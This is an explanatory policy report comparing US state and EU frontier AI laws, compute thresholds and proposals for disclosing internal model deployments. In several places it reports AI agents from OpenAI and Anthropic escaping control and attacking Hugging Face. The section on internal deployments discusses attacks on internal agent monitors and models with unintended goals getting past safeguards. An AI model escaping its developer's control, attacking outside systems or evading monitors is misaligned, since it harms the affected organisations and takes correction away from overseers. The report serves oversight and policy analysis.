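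California's Attorney General has given no public answer that would guide other developers. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether officials had rejected the claim, were still examining it, or had never looked at it. A private inquiry may still frighten OpenAI's lawyers, but it does not show other companies how closely they must follow their published frameworks.

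In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, safety experts again questioned whether the company had the protections required by the same clause, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The attack shows why people outside the company care whether these safeguards apply, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

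SB 53 made the Midas Project's accusation possible by requiring OpenAI to publish both a framework and a report on the model, which anyone could compare. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, still thought the law required very little of companies: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". Developers also learned from the episode that a specific trigger, such as "high" cyber risk, can lead to a public accusation of lawbreaking within days, which they can most easily avoid by promising less.

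### New York asks for detail

New York's legislature passed its own, stricter bill in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, having already agreed with legislators to amend it. She objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the weaker final text to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and they take effect on January 1, 2027.

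The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of SB 53, including its thresholds, its ten framework subjects and its ban on misleading statements. The most important change is that a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. This requirement gives the Attorney General an argument against a framework that merely promises appropriate measures. The strength of that argument will depend on what a court or regulator considers detailed.

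New York's act also assigns an office in the Department of Financial Services to carry it out and allows the office to write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. Large developers share the office's running costs, which gives it a source of money for expert staff that SB 53 does not provide in California. They must also file a statement with the office that identifies the company, its contacts and its main owners, and renew it every two years. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, and the office can fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to file.

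*An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate in May, would go further by requiring the office to adopt regulations on minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. Minimum standards would reduce the advantage of vague drafting, because a company could no longer escape a commitment by leaving it out. But officials would have to decide which safeguards are good enough and keep revising that decision, a difficulty that SB 53 avoids.

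### Illinois adds an outside check

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026 with approval from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The act's framework clause uses the word "approaches", as California's law does, and applies from January 1, 2028. From that date, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the act's framework and reporting duties.

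The audit can find broken promises that outsiders such as the Midas Project could not find from public documents alone. It will do less about weak promises, because under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* the auditor assesses compliance, and a developer can easily comply with a framework that commits it to little.

The act also requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their release reports machine-readable. Researchers could collect them automatically, though this won't make different companies' tests comparable. Unlike the clause on frameworks, the clause on release reports has no start date of its own, so it appears to apply when the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. For a year, Illinois would then require summaries of assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require. This should make little practical difference,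 because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail" how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
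| Who sues | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Company registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly compliance audit | None | None | From 2028 |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois penalties. Even a $3 million fine is small for a large developer. A lawsuit would probably hurt the company more by exposing its internal documents and drawing the attention of customers and investors than through the fine.

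A developer can write one framework for all three states, with enough detail for New York and enough records for an Illinois auditor. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and a company that sells a model nationwide has little reason to maintain a weaker framework for other states. The states have created a "de facto national compliance standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but whether it lasts depends on Congress.

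### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal law can override state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, and courts can also strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it bars California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

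Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

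An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the administration can discourage states from passing one. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that had the same computing threshold as SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

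The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before a court could rule. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal regulation preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes both disputes and notes that none of the administration's main actions was a statute.

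Bills in Congress could limit what states require of developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated in June 2026. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on these developers concerning the transparency of risks, outside audits or incident reports, the main subjects of the three state laws.

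On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with what she calls "floor preemption". Federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. As of late November she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. That is too few to override a presidential veto, so the bill would need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

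Matt Schruers leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), one of the trade groups that had asked for changes to SB 53. At a debate in Washington on December 1, he argued that companies need one standard for all 50 states. He said that states may define AI products differently, and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, some of which may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers all kinds of state AI laws.

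These arguments have some force against the 131 state AI bills that CCIA counts as enacted in 2025, but much less against SB 53 and its two successors. The three laws share their main definitions and reserve their heaviest duties for large companies. The industry's case would be stronger if New York's office wrote detailed rules and other states then wrote different ones.

Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has not acted. Pritzker said at the Illinois signing that many in Washington are "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Daily Herald reported. Fiefia, who shared the stage with Schruers, called states "laboratories of democracy" that give Congress examples to build on. He also criticized the proposal to freeze state laws for three years, calling that length of time "a lifetime in AI". In June, he and 202 other state lawmakers had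 warned that companies would use such a freeze to get state protections struck down in court.

Fiefia wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). SB 53 addresses these catastrophic risks. He still plans to bring back his own bill on safety plans and incident reports in the coming session, which makes sense if he sees state law as a stopgap until Congress acts.

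Alan Butler, who directs EPIC, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Courts could then resolve any remaining direct conflicts. Trahan's floor is close to this approach, but a floor would be hard to apply to laws that differ in kind. If Congress required detailed frameworks without audits, and a state required audits of much vaguer frameworks, a judge or an agency would have to decide which law protects people more.

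## Documentation duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document more about their models than California's SB 53 does, but most of this information goes to officials and business customers rather than the public. The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever it is based, and calls that company the model's provider. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. California's threshold is a thousand times higher, so the Act's basic duties apply to many companies that the American state laws do not cover.

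A company that trains a language model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and starts selling access to it in Europe in autumn 2026 must meet the duties from the day of release, because they have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, the starting date is August 2, 2027 (European Commission, 2025).

### What every provider must write

Every provider has four duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the current law.

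| What the provider prepares | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | How the provider trained and tested the model, evaluation results, architecture, data, computing power and energy use |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | Those companies | Intended tasks, use policies, architecture and size, input and output formats, integration tools, type and origin of the data |
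| Copyright policy | No set audience, but the Commission can ask for it | How the provider finds and respects copyright holders' opt-outs |
| Summary of training content | The public | The main data collections and other sources, set out on the Commission's template |

The company in the example keeps its technical documentation up to date and hands it over only if the AI Office (the Commission's department for AI) or a national authority asks. If nobody asks, no official reads it. The duty is still useful after an accident, because investigators can start from existing records and the company cannot say it never wrote anything down.

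The second document helps other businesses use the model safely. A software firm building the model into a tool that drafts letters for hospitals, for example, needs to understand what the model can and cannot do, and has duties of its own under the Act. The minimum list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* is more useful for integrating the model than for judging its safety. It includes the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights) and the maximum length of an input, but no test results. The firm could argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without test results, and the provider could reply that the Act protects its trade secrets. Article 53 has no rule for deciding between these arguments.

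The copyright policy exists because EU law lets copyright holders forbid companies from mining their works for data. A provider must use up-to-date technology to detect these opt-outs, and must respect them.

The training summary is the only document that developers must publish. According to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), the summary will list the main data collections and explain the other sources. For material collected from the web, the template asks for the most heavily used domain names, not individual works. A novelist could therefore learn that a company had copied text from a site that hosts her book, but not whether it had trained the model on the book. The summary does not cover the model's dangers.

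### When a model poses systemic risk

The company's model, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, also falls under stricter rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it classifies such a model as having systemic risk. This roughly means a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights from the abilities of the most advanced models. The threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover how a provider should count the operations.

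Article 52 gives the company two weeks to notify the European Commission once the model meets the threshold or the company knows that it will. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission should usually hear about a model before its training ends. Companies file these notifications through EU SEND, a confidential platform. The public learns much less, although the Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies this way, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains.

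Computing power is only a proxy for danger, so the Act allows for errors in both directions. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest the classification by showing that its model lacks the relevant capabilities despite the size of the training run. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. That power partly addresses the trade groups' complaint about powerful models from small companies. But the Commission has to notice the model first, and a provider below the threshold has no duty to announce it. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

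*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on from attack. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay.

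Article 55 requires these practices directly, whereas SB 53 lets developers choose their own. A provider that skips tests to avoid reporting bad results therefore violates Article 55.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the law

Article 55 leaves open how many tests are enough and what a risk assessment should look like. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025, supplies much of the detail. Signing is voluntary. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, while a company that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means" of doing so.

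The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents as an easy way to record the required information. The form covers both the technical documentation and the information for other businesses, and it marks which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Signatories keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after releasing the model. The chapter encourages them to consider publishing some of the information but does not require them to publish it.

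The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and adds two documents. The first is a framework much like the one SB 53 requires, including the level of risk the company will accept and who is responsible for managing it. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it.

The second document is the Model Report, which covers one model. Before releasing the model in the example, the company would describe to the AI Office the risks it had identified, the tests it had run, the results and the safeguards it had chosen. It would also have to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. An American system card may contain much of the same material, but its author knows that rivals and attackers will read it. In a confidential report, the company can explain exactly how testers got past a safeguard.

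The Code also sets a more demanding standard than SB 53. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. Vague promises therefore protect a company less than they do in California, because the AI Office can compare its safeguards with those of the most careful developers, and the standard rises as those developers improve. The AI Office can make this comparison only if it knows what the most careful developers do, which is a good reason for it to collect their reports.

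Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out details that would weaken safeguards or expose commercial secrets. The company initially decides what is necessary. SB 53, by contrast, generally requires publication. Europeans may therefore learn more about a model's safety from documents its developer publishes under the California law than from those it writes for EU regulators. The AI Office can read both versions, and differences between them could reveal a misleading public statement.

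### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported a slightly larger initial group. None of the large Chinese developers is on the Commission's list.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some merit, because Article 55 never mentions a framework or a Model Report. But a provider that must assess and reduce risks has to record its work if it wants to prove that it did so. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, answered doubts in the industry by saying that stakeholders had helped design the Code and that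 it was "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*) but objected to the transparency and copyright rules, which it considered harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). The Commission responded that xAI would have to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

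Staying out of the Code does not exempt either company from the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises signatories increased trust, while companies that don't sign have to persuade officials that their own methods are good enough. Each refusal makes more work for the AI Office, which has to assess a custom set of documents that may not match any other company's.

### Open models

Article 53 exempts some open-source models from the first two documents. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. A licence that permitted only academic research would probably fail this test. An exempt provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

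The exemption is reasonable for the information owed to other businesses, which can download the model and examine it. It is harder to defend for the technical documentation, because the weights do not show which tests the developer ran or what it found. An authority would want to know both if the model caused harm. The Commission could still ask for this information when checking compliance with the Act, but the developer might never have recorded it.

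Models with systemic risk get no exemption, so the company in the example would have to produce every document even if it released its model openly. Nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them, so assessment before release matters more for an open model than for one that a company can switch off.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not use its enforcement powers against providers for the first year. Those powers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

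The mildest of these powers is a request for information. The Commission can ask a provider for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends the request. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

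If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot watch the tests and prepare its model for the next round. Before appointing independent experts, the Commission checks whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and reviews their contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

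The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence of a violation.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can fine a provider only for acting intentionally or negligently, and the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

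The AI Office sent its first requests on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because he is a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office. Each request was titled "Simple request for information". A request to the provider of a general-purpose model is binding, and ignoring it can lead to a fine, whereas companies may ignore a simple request about an AI system, such as a finished chatbot.

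One set of requests concerned safety and security, covering protection against physical, human and AI-related threats, independent outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other, on copyright, went to companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Virkkunen said the first set went to about ten companies and the second to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. A Commission spokesman gave a similar total of more than 30 in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the copyright set alone, apparently mistaking the total for both sets for the copyright figure.

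The requests followed the summer's escapes of AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control. It also reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test models itself. These could make officials less dependent on developers' own tests. Virkkunen said that assessing such advanced models takes highly talented people and enough time, and that the Commission had sent companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

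In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests. She also said that companies should not market systems they themselves call very dangerous, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). This is a sensible rule for products, but it gives developers a reason to describe dangers more mildly in their Model Reports. The fines for misleading answers discourage this, provided officials can tell when a report plays down a risk. The Commission had apparently not opened formal proceedings against any provider by early December.

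The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, left these documentation duties largely alone. The consolidated text of the Act shows no changes to Article 51 or Article 53. The Omnibus postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also added a ban, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

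### Objections from companies and from the public's side

Companies complain mainly about the burden. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties by two years because the rules were unclear and overlapping. The Commission refused. It has since argued that the Code reduces paperwork and gives signatories more legal certainty, and it could also cite the year in which it enforced nothing. The largest developers can probably manage the work, since they need many of the same records for California. The objection is stronger for a small company that trains a modest model and sells it without making it open source. Such a company has to produce all four documents with far fewer staff, and the €15 million ceiling on fines could exceed its yearly revenue, although the Commission must consider the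 gravity and duration of a violation when setting a fine.

Copyright holders have the opposite complaint, that the training summaries reveal too little. Virkkunen has defended the template as an "easy-to-use document" that helps to build trust, and the Commission says only limited information about the origin of training data was available before. A list of large sources helps a publisher decide whom to question, but it can't establish whether a company used a particular book, and the Act's preamble says the AI Office should not check training data work by work. For now, the more basic problem is that some companies have published no summary, which the August requests do address.

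Secrecy is the most serious objection for anyone who sees disclosure as a check on corporate power. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. In formal proceedings, the accused provider can ask to see the Commission's file, and its outside lawyers and experts may read documents that the provider itself may not. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups have no such right under the Commission's procedural rules. Businesses that build on a model have a statutory right to complain about its provider. If their complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear them before closing the case, but the procedural rules give campaign groups no similar right.

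The Commission justifies confidentiality as protection for business secrets. It has opened a new complaint tool for anyone who suspects a violation and a separate channel for whistleblowers. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. These measures may help the AI Office find violations, but they don't let outsiders judge whether it acts on what it knows. When the Commission confirmed the first requests on September 1, it would not say which companies had received them or where they were based. The public learned two of the names from an interview more than five weeks later.

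## Reporting computing power and models used only inside the company

European officials can ask a provider how much computing power went into a model. American officials briefly received similar information, but no federal rule has required it since January 2025. Regulators want the figure because a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, months before anyone can test the finished model. Computing power also tracks capability loosely, since if two developers use similar methods and data, the one that uses more computing power usually gets the more capable model.

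### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the total from the model's design:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters active for each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N can be much smaller than the model's full size. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters.

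A model with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters and 4 × 10¹³ training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This total is almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the developer would have to notify the European Commission. It is also 4% below California's threshold of 10²⁶. If the developer then adds 10% to the total through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results, the count rises to about 1.06 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model in California. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says that California's count includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. If it didn't, a developer could stay under the threshold by moving more of its training into these later stages.

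For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 4.05 × 10¹¹ parameters and was trained on about 1.56 × 10¹³ tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, matching the figure Meta published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Developers can also calculate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached in practice.

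### Why the threshold misses some capable models

Developers keep getting the same performance from less computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the amount needed had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the model in the example two years later with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, far below California's threshold. The estimate is uncertain, but even if the amount halved only every 14 months, the slow end of Epoch's range, the developer would need less than a third of the original computing power.

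Computing power used to answer questions does not count towards the threshold either. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, instead of 1,000, uses roughly 100 times as much computing power on the answer and may solve much harder problems, but its training total stays the same. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*, the California Report described the industry's shift towards this "inference scaling" before SB 53 became law.

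A third gap comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. If the model in the example generates 10¹³ tokens of training text for a smaller model with 2 × 10¹⁰ parameters, generating the text takes about 8 × 10²⁴ operations and training the smaller model takes 1.2 × 10²⁴. The total of 9.2 × 10²⁴ is below even the EU's threshold, although the smaller model may have learned some of the larger one's most dangerous skills.

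A fixed threshold can also cover too many models as hardware gets cheaper and ordinary developers can afford larger training runs. Orrick notes that California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Bommasani and colleagues wanted thresholds that also considered a model's capabilities and its effects after release, such as its number of commercial users, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025). Those are better measures of danger, but a company cannot count a model's users before the model exists. Computing power is more useful than test results for deciding which companies should report early, but less useful for deciding what to do about a particular model.

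### The federal reporting rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required early reports from AI developers based on computing power. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10²³ operations. Companies also had to report the location and total power of any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At its theoretical top speed, such a cluster could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

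Biden did this without a new statute by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industrial production for national defence and collect confidential information about what companies can produce. Critics objected that Congress had not meant the act to be used to supervise AI research. The government had a reasonable case for surveying an industry with obvious military uses, but permanent safety oversight would have been harder to defend on the same basis.

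In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Companies would have reported any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and the department would then have sent them detailed questions. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the department never adopted the rule.

The state laws do not replace those reports. SB 53, for example, does not require developers to report their computing totals, so it would be hard to catch a developer that trains a model slightly above the threshold and claims to be slightly below it.

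### What the figures reveal to rivals

A training total shows rivals the scale of a company's investment but reveals little about how it built its model. The 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the example could come from training a model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters on 4 × 10¹³ tokens, or one with twice as many parameters on half as many tokens. Advance notice is more sensitive because it can reveal when a company will have its next model ready. A breakdown of the total could also reveal how much the company relies on reinforcement learning.

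Outsiders can already estimate many of the totals. Epoch AI uses the formula above when a developer publishes the model's size and training data, and otherwise works from reports about chips and training time or from the model's test results. It also tracks the construction of large data centres through satellite images and permits. A rival can use these estimates to judge roughly how much a competitor spent, but a regulator needs more precision. Even Epoch's more confident estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or three, while the model in the example crossed California's threshold with an extra 10%. A legal duty to report a model's total after release would therefore help officials much more than it would help rivals.

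Anyone who knows which chips a company used can convert computing power into energy use, or the reverse. If each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a training run of 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 100 gigawatt-hours, roughly a year's electricity for 10,000 American homes. Under the EU's AI Act, providers that don't know a model's energy use may use computing power to estimate it for the technical documentation they keep. Separate EU rules make operators of all but small data centres report their yearly energy and water use. Those reports help people who plan power grids, but they don't identify the models trained at each data centre.

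### Models at work before release

In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and found three internal models that outperformed any public model. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. Reports covering only released models would therefore have misled readers about the trend.

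Internal models can also do damage that models released to customers cannot. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that AI research agents have insider-level access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took control of such an agent could subtly influence the systems the company builds next.

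SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do so every three months unless they give the office another reasonable schedule in writing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the summaries are exempt from the state's Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them with a records request. New York's RAISE Act also requires confidential quarterly summaries.

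The word "any" is a weakness, because a developer that makes few assessments has little to summarise. Its framework must describe how it manages the risk from internal use, so a developer that made no assessments might be breaking its own framework. But SB 53 does not specify what a summary should contain, and a developer could try to comply with a paragraph stating that the risk remains low. The state has had the right to these summaries since January 2026, but the public cannot judge their quality.

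### What a useful report would contain

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal for filling this gap. It defines internal deployment more broadly than most researchers do, including any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. This is sensible because a model that rewrites a company's training code poses much the same risk whether or not the public can use it.

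The proposal has four categories, each with its own benefits and risks.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, their scores on coding and research tests, and their share of the computing power used to run models in-house | Outsiders can follow progress before release | Rivals learn about research plans and may speed up their own |
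| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and how much of their work people review | Outsiders can judge how far the damage from a failure might spread | Rivals learn about private methods, and the company may attract bad publicity |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards, attempts to defeat them, and results of misalignment tests | Experts can find weaknesses that the company missed | Attackers, or a model with unintended goals, learn how to get past the safeguards |
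| Governance | Who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it responds to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can judge whether the company's controls are adequate | The company may avoid looking for problems it would have to report |

Charnock and colleagues give a good example of how opening safeguards to experts helps. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An attacker could have used the same findings before Anthropic fixed them, so not all the details should be public. Charnock and colleagues would publish summaries and give the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted evaluators.

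Confidentiality does less to reduce the risk in the governance category, because officials would still read the company's findings. Charnock and colleagues also worry that a company could use a rival's weaker controls as an excuse not to improve its own.

They recognise that the whole list would be a lot of work, so they suggest that developers start with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
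- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- Which safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is probably the most useful, because officials could compare the answers over time. If the share fell from 90% to 30% in a year, they would know that people had given up a lot of direct oversight, even if every safety test still looked good. The method of review matters too, since an engineer who approves hundreds of changes a day may technically review all of them without understanding many. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a fuller version could include the number of defects reviewers find, though they think such data may belong in private reports.

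Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if they significantly changed how they used their internal models. A company that reported on January 1 and began letting its agents edit training code on January 20 would have to report again then, not wait until April. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report to an extra section in a system card, because the card might cover only the work that went into the model being released.

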